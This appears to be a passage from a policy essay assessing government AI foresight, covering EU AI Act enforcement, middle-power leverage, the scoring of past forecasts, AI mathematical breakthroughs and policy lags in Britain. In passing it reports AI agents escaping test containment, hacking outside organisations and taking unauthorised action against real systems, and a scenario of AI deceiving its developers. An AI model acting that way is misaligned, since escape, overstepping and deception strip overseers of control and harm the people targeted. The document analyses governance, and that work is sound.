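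The European Commission has used its powers cautiously so far. It says it prefers private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Rules on how developers must provide access to their models came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent them formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. In early December the Commission was still assessing their replies and might open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing'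 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

There are signs of weakness. Soares notes that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required on an earlier escape, in May. Pisonero Hernández reported in June that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. One researcher told Soares that even the power to restrict a model is limited, because a developer can say it has shut the model down and is now using another.

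Still, four months is too short a time to call the law a failure. When the EU's rules for large online platforms took effect in 2023, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but its early cases produced no fines in the first year. Christoph thinks platforms took the rules more seriously anyway. The private dialogues make the record harder to judge, because a company could change its safety procedures after one without outsiders learning why.

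### Supply-chain chokepoints

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that nobody can easily replace. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) recommends that countries specialise in one part of the chain to gain more control over AI. The Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) thinks holding a chokepoint can give a country leverage far beyond its ordinary diplomatic weight.

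In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan tested this idea by interviewing senior former American and Dutch officials. From 2022 to 2024 their governments negotiated over a less advanced ASML machine that the United States wanted to keep out of China. In November 2022 the Dutch trade minister insisted that Washington could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too". Two months later, the Dutch agreed to limit exports. In October 2023 the United States applied its own licensing rules to more of the Dutch machines, and the Netherlands then extended its controls to match.

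The former American officials regretted waiting to use their toughest rule, but none of them said they had delayed for fear of Dutch retaliation. They waited mainly because the Biden administration preferred working with allies to coercing them. ASML builds its most advanced machines under an American licence, with light sources from San Diego, so a Dutch embargo would have damaged the Netherlands' most important technology company as well. Dylan concludes that a country must have an asset the leading power cannot replace, lose less than its opponent if supplies stop, and be able to withstand retaliation.

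This is one case, from before 2025, and the Dutch never threatened an embargo. It also concerned trade with China rather than the safety of AI systems. But it is discouraging, because ASML is about as strong a chokepoint as any middle-sized country is likely to have. ASML's machines mattered to the future of Chinese chipmaking, and therefore of Chinese AI, but Washington mostly decided what to do about them.

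Even a successful threat might work only once. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that suppliers could diversify away from a country that had used its leverage. Chokepoints are also a crude way to make AI safer. Withholding a chipmaking machine might reduce the supply of computing power some years later, but it would not make a model due for release next month any safer.

Winter-Levy still finds chokepoints valuable in almost every future, mainly as a way to keep access to the best models. Leicht's *A roadmap for AI middle powers* likewise advises countries to offer the great powers something in return for sharing. Access is a reasonable goal, but gaining it does not by itself change what anyone builds. A country may even have used up leverage that could have helped it ask for safer systems.

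### Testing institutes

Government testing institutes try to find out what models can do, ideally before release. Across ten evaluation runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. With findings like these, a government can ask a developer to fix specific problems.

Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results. A body without this power can influence AI development only through others, such as a developer that wants to avoid embarrassment, a large customer, or a regulator with the powers the EU now has.

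Access is a second weakness. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, but an American order like the one in June could immediately end such an arrangement. The AI Office at least has the legal power to demand access, although it could hardly enforce a demand if the US government forbade the company to comply.

### Standards and coalitions

Countries that are too small to bargain alone can agree on common rules. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals worth about $10 million, argues that countries without frontier developers can still influence the course of AI. One of its examples is the Singapore Consensus, for which Singapore brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for safety research. A participant at Singapore's 2018 workshop had suggested a similar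 role as go-between. The Consensus may influence which safety methods are available to developers, but no company has to use them.

Most national rules have the same limitation. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required developers to evaluate their models. Prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as the systems' abilities, so most of them steer the effects of AI.

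Middle powers could pool their influence. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that together they can preserve real choices, although none can match the United States or China alone. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) reports a proposal for Canada and the EU to draft a charter for such countries. *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argues, however, that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent.

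A coalition would also have to want safer AI. According to Stanford FSI, debates about AI sovereignty rarely focus on shared catastrophic threats. In many of these countries, people worry more about depending on foreign companies. If that continues, a successful coalition might win cheaper access to AI and local data centres without changing the developers' safety decisions.

A coalition might need less force than the second premise implies, because some AI companies may want to slow down. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. A company that wants to slow down, but not while its rivals race ahead, might welcome a rule that binds them all. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, offered to bring the leading laboratories together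 to discuss the pace of development. That is a modest form of steering, and it would still need the cooperation of Washington and Beijing.

### Is the effort wasted?

The first two premises do not fully support the third. Even if steering will probably fail, it may be worth attempting when it takes few resources and the possible harm is very large. A more persuasive version of the argument is that steering takes money and political goodwill away from something better. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Leicht argues that domestic rules in these countries never did much to constrain frontier development and that using them for this purpose has become counterproductive. Enforcement of the AI Act is politically fragile, and treaties cannot bind an American government determined to keep control of its own AI industry. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) want middle powers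 to compete at adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies.

AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* offers some support for that priority. It says that countries with frontier developers have far more influence over the technology, but that other countries are very important to how it affects people's lives.

But the two kinds of steering often need the same staff and equipment. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) concludes that dependent states most need the ability to evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain. A government that hires people to test models for its own power stations can also send their findings to the developer or to the AI Office. Even if the developer ignores the findings, the government knows which models to keep out of its power stations.

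It therefore makes sense for a small country acting alone to focus mostly on the effects of AI. But the case for ignoring its development is weak, especially for an EU member, whose ministers and officials help shape how the whole bloc uses its powers.

### Do policy-off scenarios teach passivity?

The British scenarios have a related problem of method, because they are policy-off only for the UK. In Augmented Growth, for example, the American government uses "policy levers to exert control over the direction" of the leading companies. An official who reads several such futures sees the American, Chinese and EU governments making decisions while the British government waits for the results, and might well conclude that Britain has little influence over AI.

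The argument for using a baseline without a policy is that testing the policy requires one, just as a drug trial needs patients who have not taken the drug. GO-Science also says that better futures are possible "with the right intervention".

This is a good defence for policies whose effects stay mostly in Britain, such as retraining. It works less well for diplomacy, which is supposed to change what other governments do. Suppose the Foreign Office wants to know whether to spend more on negotiating safety standards. In Augmented Growth, allied countries have already agreed on standards, so the negotiators seem to add nothing. In Transformation Economy, countries hardly cooperate, so the negotiators seem certain to fail. Neither scenario shows whether British negotiators could move the world from the second scenario to the first, although persuading other governments is one of the few ways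 Britain could influence frontier development.

GO-Science could add a version of each scenario in which Britain acts and other governments respond. This would require guessing the responses, and civil servants might be tempted to assume that other governments would follow the British minister's lead.

### Determinism and false confidence

Technological determinism is the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that societies can only follow. Some people working in and around government foresight have long criticized this belief. In 2013, Dreyer and Stang objected to economic models that took technology as given, and in 2017 the Finnish Committee for the Future rejected determinism outright.

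The history of supersonic travel supports them. Britain and France built Concorde, but in 1973 the United States, which had not built a supersonic airliner of its own, banned civil supersonic flights over its territory. The ban limited access to a large market and, along with high fuel costs, helped confine the aircraft to a few routes, mostly across the Atlantic.

A determinist could argue that competition makes AI different. No country became weaker by keeping Concorde from flying over its cities, but a country that refuses advanced AI may fall behind its rivals in wealth and weapons. This pressure comes from governments' distrust of one another, so agreements they can verify might reduce it.

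Overstating control also has dangers. A minister who expects international standards to keep AI safe may neglect to prepare for their failure. Dutch officials who believed what their trade minister said in November 2022 would have been badly prepared for the American rules that followed. A government can also succeed in steering and regret the result, as Singapore did with "Stop at Two".

Governments can guard against both mistakes by preparing for the possibility that their attempts to steer AI will fail. Britain could press for safety standards abroad and still require its hospitals to rehearse working without AI. The rehearsals would be useful if other countries never adopted the standards, and they would not make adoption less likely.

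### What would settle the question

Several developments would be strong evidence that a government without frontier developers can steer development:

- A developer changes how it trains or contains its models, or delays a release worldwide, because such a government required it. A change that applies only in Europe would be much weaker evidence.
- The Commission makes a developer's promise about training or containment binding, and inspectors later confirm that the company has kept it.
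- A testing institute with no legal powers finds a dangerous ability, and the developer holds the model back as a result.
- A country with a chokepoint threatens to use it, and a great power changes its AI policy.

The argument for adaptation would be stronger if the Commission ordered a change to a model and the developer left Europe rather than make it, or if the Commission withdrew the order under American pressure. It would also be stronger if developers complied for years by producing documents without changing their models or release dates.

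It will be hard to establish whether a government caused a company to change course. Several leading developers have said they favour a slower pace, so one might delay a model for its own reasons and credit the regulator, or delay it because of the regulator and present the decision as its own. A company that first refused an order and then complied would provide better evidence than one that announced a voluntary change. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, the result to look for is a change in how they contain models during tests, in California as well as in Europe.

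## How well did the units anticipate what AI would do?

Governments need some warning of what AI will be able to do, whether they hope to steer it or only to adapt to it. Foresight units have written about AI for about a decade, long enough to compare some of their statements with events, but the comparison is difficult because the units mostly avoided saying what they thought would happen.

### Why scenarios resist scoring

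Forecasts given as probabilities are easy to check. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose that in January 2026 one person gave a 10% chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis that year, and another gave 70%. AI did prove it, so the first person scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Readers can compare forecasters' average scores over many questions to judge whom to trust.

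Scenario writers give no probabilities to put into the formula. GO-Science excludes likelihoods from its 2026 report and says the real future will combine elements of every scenario and may move from one to another, a claim that no single event could disprove. Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures says its cards are "not predictions", and American intelligence analysts offered "an array of possible futures" in 2021, according to CBS News.

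This reticence is reasonable because officials use scenarios to test plans, and an unlikely scenario may expose more weaknesses than a likely one. A scenario that does not happen is therefore not a failed forecast. But a unit that publishes five scenarios is still claiming that they cover the range of futures worth preparing for. If events fall outside that range, officials have prepared for the wrong things.

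### A fair test

The units never claimed to predict, so it seems fair to ask whether their range of futures included what happened and whether they named the developments that later mattered most.

For both questions, a statement should get credit only if some realistic outcome would have counted against it; otherwise it is too vague to judge. A weather service that considers anything from −20°C to 40°C plausible for tomorrow will never be wrong, and a foresight unit that lists a hundred dangers will probably include the right ones.

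Most of the statements concern 2030 or later, but some can be proved wrong sooner, because developers rarely lose an ability once they have it. If AI in 2026 can already do something that a unit thought might be beyond it in 2030, the unit set its lower limit too low. According to Global Village Space's *US predictions for 2040 are alarming*, the American analysts expected automation and AI to remove 9% of the world's jobs by 2040 and transform a third. These figures are unusually precise, but nobody can check them until 2040.

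### Twelve statements

The table applies the test to twelve statements, with at least one from each government or organisation covered so far. Three of the British statements come from the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. The American warning that synthetic media could destabilise societies comes from the 2021 *Global Trends* report, as quoted by GRC World Forums. Much of the evidence on outcomes comes from GO-Science's 2026 review.

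| Source and date | Statement | Position by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, 2016 | Will people be displaced or replaced entirely? Will governments and unions push back? Which countries will keep up? | Some governments now regulate AI, but a question cannot be wrong | Too vague |
| US intelligence, 2017 | AI will change industries faster than economies can adjust | About one in four British firms uses AI; entry-level hiring has slowed, for unclear reasons | Too vague |
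| Finland, 2017 | Experts tell MPs that graduates face little risk of extensive automation | AI automates much programming; large job losses are unproven | Partly contradicted |
| UK defence, 2018 | Automation will spread faster than the machines of the Industrial Revolution | ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users within three years | Borne out |
| Singapore, 2021 | Training AI uses fast-growing amounts of computing and energy | Planned data centres are among the largest building projects in history | Borne out |
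| US intelligence, 2021 | Fake media could destabilise societies | Fakes are common, but nobody has defined "destabilise" | Too vague |
| UK, 2023 | A few companies will build frontier AI | A few still do, some of them Chinese | Borne out |
| UK, 2023 | AI will enable cyberattacks | In 2025 AI carried out 80–90% of a Chinese espionage campaign | Borne out |
| UK, 2023 | In the least capable future for 2030, AI struggles with complex reasoning | AI completes software tasks that take experts 12 hours | Contradicted |
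| Canada, 2024 | By about 2027, people cannot tell what is true | The survey set no threshold | Too vague |
| European Commission, 2025 | Advanced models pose risks of misuse, malfunction or misalignment | AI agents have escaped tests and hacked other organisations | Borne out |
| OECD, 2026 | Progress may stall at about the level of late 2025 | AI improved greatly during 2026 | Contradicted |

Five statements were borne out, three were contradicted and four were too vague to judge. This count means little, because another reader might choose different statements and get a different tally. The statements that held up either predicted that an existing trend would continue or named a danger without saying how large it would be. All three that failed claimed a limit on what AI could do.

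Singapore is an exception. Its 2016 card described IBM's Watson as equal to doctors, but Watson disappointed many hospitals, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022. The card was right that AI would become more capable and cheaper, but its example was poorly chosen and it overstated what Watson could already do. It was better on who might be affected than the Centre for Strategic Futures' work in 2021. The card's examples included lawyers, whereas the Centre wrote mainly about blue-collar workers and the gig economy. In 2026 GO-Science reported that 99% of business use of AI was for cognitive tasks done on a computer.

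### Naming what mattered

By late 2026, three developments stood out: AI agents that act without step-by-step instructions, Chinese models nearly as capable as the American ones, and AI's rapid improvement at doing research.

In October 2023, British officials listed loss of control over an autonomous model among eight categories of risk, although AI agents at the time often got stuck in loops. The European Commission warned about misalignment almost two years later. The Canadian survey, published between the two, included no question about loss of control.

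The British were less accurate about companies. They expected OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to build the frontier models of the near future, and thought Amazon and Apple might join them within 18 months. They did not name a Chinese company, but fifteen months later DeepSeek, which is Chinese, released a model that had cost much less to train than its Western rivals. Most of the experts they consulted also thought open-source models would not catch up with the leading laboratories. Open-source models are still behind, but GO-Science now puts the gap at around three months. A regulator who had planned for a lasting gap would have been badly prepared for dangerous abilities to become freely available so soon.

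In 2021, Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures used figures on computing power only to show AI's environmental impact, but the figures could also have supported a forecast of what AI would do. They implied that computing power was growing roughly elevenfold each year. Even if the Centre's staff had assumed that growth would slow to fourfold a year, close to the long-run average, they could have expected a thousandfold increase between 2021 and 2026 (4⁵ = 1,024). Researchers had by 2021 published evidence that language models improve predictably with more computing power and data. Combined with the expected growth, this evidence would have suggested much more capable AI within five years.

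### The low end of the June 2026 scenarios

In GO-Science's second set of scenarios, published on 15 June 2026, Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the least capable AI that it considered plausible for 2030. In both, AI supports scientific advances, but people still have to step in occasionally. It has limited ability to come up with novel insights, carry out open-ended tasks or keep skills it learns after deployment. GO-Science adds, in its definition of the lowest capability score, that such systems cannot drive breakthroughs autonomously.

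In GO-Science's two lowest scenarios, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. GO-Science adds mathematics to that list only in the middle scenarios, where progress continues at its recent pace. It therefore thought it plausible that AI would still not outperform expert mathematicians in 2030.

There were already signs that this was too low. In February a challenge called First Proof gave AI models a week to answer ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). On 20 May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) reports that the company described it as a general-purpose reasoning model that was not built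 for mathematics. An entry in GO-Science's reference list shows that its staff were still checking sources on the day of the announcement.

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, and by mid-September AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October, less than four months after the scenarios came out, OpenAI released 372 more results. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) listed among the most important a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any fast method can approximate the answers to certain hard problems, and faster ways to multiply large numbers and to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the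 Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson 2026).

### What events have overtaken, and what they have not

The clause about novel insights is out of date. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for many years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code". Moshkovitz called it "alien" but suspected that a more natural proof might exist. A system that recombined familiar methods would hardly have surprised someone who knew them so well.

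The claim that AI cannot drive breakthroughs autonomously has also held up poorly, though what counts as autonomous is debatable. Alpöge was working with Anthropic's models when they proved the Riemann hypothesis, and people had posed all the famous problems that AI solved.

For the same reason, the proofs are poor evidence of how well AI handles open-ended tasks. GO-Science defines these as tasks with no single objective answer or fixed procedure, where success depends on judgement. Proving a stated conjecture is nearly the opposite, because a computer can check the result. Aaronson describes the researchers affected as those who cared about solving "crisply-stated problems". Deciding which problems deserve attention and explaining the answers require other skills. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from AI, and found its important claims scattered throughout and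 its citations often irrelevant. A graduate student would have to rewrite such a paper, even if the proof were brilliant.

The proofs also don't show that AI keeps skills it learns after deployment. OpenAI found a faster way to multiply matrices in October and proved in November that no method could be fundamentally faster. A model could have read the October paper before starting on the November one without having learned anything lasting from the earlier work. To test the clause, someone would have to give a released model weeks of practice at an unfamiliar job and see whether it still did the job better a month later without its notes.

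GO-Science could defend Slow Burn on the grounds that it covers much more than capability. Public opposition, legal liability and unreliable systems could still keep businesses from using AI widely, even if it continues to prove theorems. A department that has tested a plan against Slow Burn can still use that work, but it should check whether the plan assumed scientists would have years before AI began to produce original research.

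In Take-Off, the most extreme of GO-Science's scenarios, AI compresses decades of scientific breakthroughs into years, starting in 2029. Progress in mathematics had begun to look like that by autumn 2026, but there was much less evidence of it in open-ended work. GO-Science acknowledges that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning strong in some areas and weak in others, but gives each scenario a single capability score. Separate scores for work that a computer can check and work that it cannot would have allowed for a 2026 in which AI scored 5 on the first and perhaps 2 on the second.

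### What outside forecasters expected

It would be unfair to blame civil servants for missing what specialists also missed. In 2023 the British officials cited surveys from 2011 to 2022 in which researchers' estimates of when there would be a 50% chance of human-level AI ranged from 2040 to 2068. Forecasts on some prediction websites put AGI much sooner. The officials' own experts gave dates from 2025 onwards, so their range allowed for fast progress at least as much as the surveys did. Late in 2023 Elon University canvassed technology experts on AI's effects by 2040 and also found a broad range of opinion (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *Experts Imagine the Impact of AI by 2040*, 2024).

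Mathematicians and computer scientists did not do much better when the events were closer. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI could help a researcher who was stuck but "almost certainly can't write the whole research paper" (quoted in Willison 2025). In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt put current models at about the level of a contest problem, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. His description may have been fair at the time, but it was obsolete by May. Around the same time the research group Epoch AI published a list of open problems it considered worthy targets for AI, all deliberately below the level of the Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson reported.

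Even the developers were unsure. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that when OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, and regretted that the ten included no Millennium Prize problems "(yet)". One of the ten was a quantum computing problem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) described "a complicated mix of feelings". On 19 November, a dinner guest asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years away from proving the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson advised against being sure, and woke the next morning to news of an AI proof.

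Some outsiders did anticipate it. One commenter on Aaronson's blog had bet a penny that somebody would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. But when enough people make predictions, someone will have predicted almost any outcome, and a foresight unit in 2025 had no obvious way to tell this commenter from the others.

GO-Science has a little less excuse than Litt because it published after the May result. Still, its lower limit was close to mainstream expert opinion at the start of the year, and the units' mistakes were mostly ordinary.

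### Why the units missed

Caution is one possible explanation. Officials write for ministers, clear their drafts with colleagues and know that journalists may quote a dramatic sentence. Caution probably accounts for many of the vague statements in the table, since a claim that something "could" happen is hard to attack. It is a less convincing explanation for the low limit in June 2026, because the same report includes something far more alarming, an AI system that deceives its developers and might threaten humanity's existence.

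Reliance on consulted experts is a better explanation for that case. GO-Science thanks 16 outside experts for advice or peer review. One worked at Google DeepMind, but none worked at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose unreleased models produced the autumn's proofs. The British officials recognised this problem in 2023, when they wrote that people inside the leading companies might know more about the next generation of models than anyone else. Units also tend to consult the same people. GO-Science's list, for example, includes Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD's trajectories. When two units agree, they may therefore be repeating the same experts' opinions.

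Consulting more company staff would bring in the commercial bias that the British officials warned about in 2023. Units could instead ask specialists to name a task that AI cannot do and say what would change their minds. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptics did something similar twenty years ago. They said it would be time to panic when AI agents broke out of containment and hacked websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems. Both had happened by September 2026. Those informal warning signs were easier to check than most official scenarios.

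Long revision cycles explain some of the older misses, such as the absence of ChatGPT from Singapore's 2021 forces, but they don't explain a lower limit that was out of date in less than four months. To correct that limit, GO-Science would have needed a way to change a single clause without rewriting the whole set of scenarios. It could publish two or three events alongside each scenario that would rule it out, and amend or withdraw the scenario when one occurs. "AI proves a conjecture that specialists have failed to prove for decades" would have been a good candidate for Slow Burn.

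## Did the framing of AI make policy earlier or later?

Either framing could make policy earlier or later. A government that sees AI as an outside trend might act late because it thinks there is little it can do, or early because it takes the change for granted and starts preparing. A government that sees AI as a risk it can steer might legislate sooner, or spend years arguing about which policy to use. The dates of reports and policies can rule out some of these possibilities, but they can't show by themselves why a government acted.

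### Three dates for each danger

Three dates are needed for each danger: the first clear warning in a foresight document, the first funded or binding measure to address it, and the first serious harm. The policy lag is the time from the warning to the measure. A measure is timely if it comes before the harm, so the length of the lag alone does not determine whether a government acted in time.

All three dates involve judgement. A warning is clear if a reader could tell from it what might go wrong. Voluntary guidance does not count as a measure, because it commits no money and has no legal force. A programme to speed up AI adoption does not count as a response to a warning about AI's dangers. Money and law need separate dates, since a government can found an institute in weeks but spend years on a statute.

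| Date | Government | Foresight | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2016 | Singapore | "Human substitution" card | |
| May 2017 | Finland | | AI programme begins |
| Dec 2017 | Finland | MPs' answer on the future of work | |
| Apr 2018 | EU | | European AI strategy |
| 2019 | Singapore | Write-up of the 2018 workshop | Voluntary governance framework; first national AI strategy |
| Apr 2021 | EU | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
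| Sep 2021 | UK | | National AI strategy |
| Apr 2023 | UK | GO-Science starts consulting on frontier AI | £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models |
| Oct 2023 | UK | *Future risks of frontier AI* | |
| Nov 2023 | UK | | AI Safety Summit; AI Safety Institute opens |
| Dec 2023 | EU | | Negotiators agree on the AI Act |
| Dec 2023 | Singapore | | Second national AI strategy |
| Apr 2024 | EU | ESPAS mentions AI "taking over" | |
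| May 2024 | Singapore | | Voluntary framework for generative AI |
| Jul 2024 | UK | | New government promises rules for the most powerful models |
| Aug 2024 | EU | | AI Act enters into force |
| Apr 2025 | UK | First full scenarios | |
| Sep 2025 | EU | Commission's foresight report warns of misalignment | |
| Jun 2026 | UK | Second set of scenarios | |
| Aug 2026 | EU | | AI Office gains its enforcement powers |
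| Nov 2026 | UK | | Prime Minister puts an international agreement ahead of an AI bill |

### One lag in full: AI-enabled cyberattacks on Britain

British officials warned in *Future risks of frontier AI* that AI would make cyberattacks easier. The paper came out on 25 October 2023 with *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

The AI Safety Institute, which tests models for abilities of this kind, opened on 2 November, eight days after the warning. That is too short a time to design an institute, and ministers had already announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the institute in April, six months before the warning.

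The harm came on 26 November 2026, when a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). Online services were taken down as a precaution, but people still received benefits and pensions, according to *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026). The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", but Downing Street said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" this. Burnham did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. If investigators find that AI played little part, the first serious harm of this kind has yet to happen.

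By then 1,128 days had passed since the warning, and the bill meant to strengthen Britain's cyber defences was still not law. Narayan had told Parliament in October that it was in the House of Lords. The bill would make operators of essential services, such as hospitals and water companies, report serious attacks within 24 hours. But passing it sooner might not have helped the DWP. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the government will now amend the bill to promise a review of whether the rules should cover government services.

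Britain therefore provided money in time but was late to legislate. Being in time means only that a measure came before the attack, not that it was effective. The attack happened even though the institute had been testing models for three years, but without the institute there might have been worse attacks.

### Warnings that came after the measures

| Danger | First clear warning | First funded or binding measure | Lag | First serious harm |
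|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: machines replace workers | Dec 2016 | National training credit, Jan 2016 | −11 months | Not established |
| Singapore: AI decisions nobody can explain | 2017 | Only a voluntary framework, Jan 2019 | Does not count | Not established |
| Finland: automated decisions without limits | 2017–18 | Law on automated decisions by public bodies, May 2023 | About 5 years | Not established |
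| EU: loss of control over advanced AI | Apr 2024 | AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, Aug 2024 | 4 months | 2026, if agents hacking outside organisations counts |
| UK: AI-enabled cyberattacks | Oct 2023 | Taskforce, Apr 2023 | −6 months | Nov 2026 |
| UK: loss of control, counting only binding measures | Oct 2023 | None | Over 37 months so far | Not established |

A warning cannot have caused a measure that came before it. When Singapore's officers wrote the card about machines replacing workers, the government was already spending money on that worry by giving citizens aged 25 and over S$500 each for training.

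The EU belongs in the same group despite its apparent four-month lead, because the law came before the foresight. Negotiators agreed on the text of the AI Act in December 2023, before ESPAS published its sentence about AI taking over. When the Commission's foresight staff called in 2025 for the EU to assess the risks of misaligned models, developers of the most advanced models already had a legal duty to do so. An older paper from one of the EU's many other foresight teams could change this result, but nothing in the two main series does.

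How quickly the EU appears to have acted depends on which of the Act's dates is used. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Regulators could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026, 63 months after the proposal and after that year's first escapes by AI agents. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

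### Britain's missing law

Britain's longest delay in making policy is also the hardest to attribute to a lack of warnings, because ministers had accepted the warning within nine months. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February of that year, Labour's technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, had said a Labour government would legally require companies to share testing data, and the King's Speech in July repeated the promise in vaguer terms, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*.

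The government did not then legislate, and the King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any power to see a model before its release, to make companies report incidents or to stop a deployment. The institute can ask for all of these, but companies can refuse.

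In October the AI minister told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He made this a request because no law allowed him to order developers to withhold a system.

The delay probably had several causes other than ignorance of the danger. Ministers wanted growth, and the technology secretary called AI "a key driver of economic strength and hard power" in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* review, published in January 2026. The US government had turned against regulation. Britain also depends on the goodwill of American companies for early access to their models, and Narayan described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to keep it. That dependence gives the UK government a reason to be lenient with firms it might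 regulate, though no minister has given this explanation.

The closest thing to a binding measure is an amendment to the cyber bill. The government tabled it on 19 October and will set out the details in secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Parliament passes it in that form, the lag might end through a bill that is mainly about cyber security.

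A dedicated AI law is further off. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit in November 2027, and wants common principles before any British bill. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that there is no timetable for a bill and that Burnham accepts some safeguards may have to start before the summit. If Parliament waited for the Compact, the lag would be at least four years.

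### Did foresight cause any of it?

In Britain, the decision to act seems to have come first and prompted the foresight work. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced the AI Safety Summit in June 2023, and officials wrote the October paper to inform it. At the summit, China, the EU, the US and more than twenty others signed a declaration on safe frontier AI. The paper may have shaped what delegates discussed, but it can't have caused the meeting.

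The release of ChatGPT is a more likely explanation for the timing of policy than the framing of AI. GO-Science wrote that the new language and image models of 2022 "significantly increased attention" to AI. Their release could have prompted both the office's scenarios and the government's spending, even if neither influenced the other.

Outside advisers had more direct access to ministers. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, two weeks before announcing the summit. External experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, reviewed DSIT's discussion paper. When the same small group advises ministers and helps officials write about the future, it is hard to tell whether the advice or the papers persuaded ministers.

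The clearest recent test is Burnham's warning to MPs in November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. GO-Science had described exactly that in its Take-Off scenario five months earlier. Yet the Prime Minister's Office traces the warning to conversations with the AI Security Institute and the leaders of AI companies, and does not mention the scenarios. Burnham asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him. *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports the letter's central point, that AI could advance faster than humans can control it. The minister's October statement doesn't mention the scenarios either.

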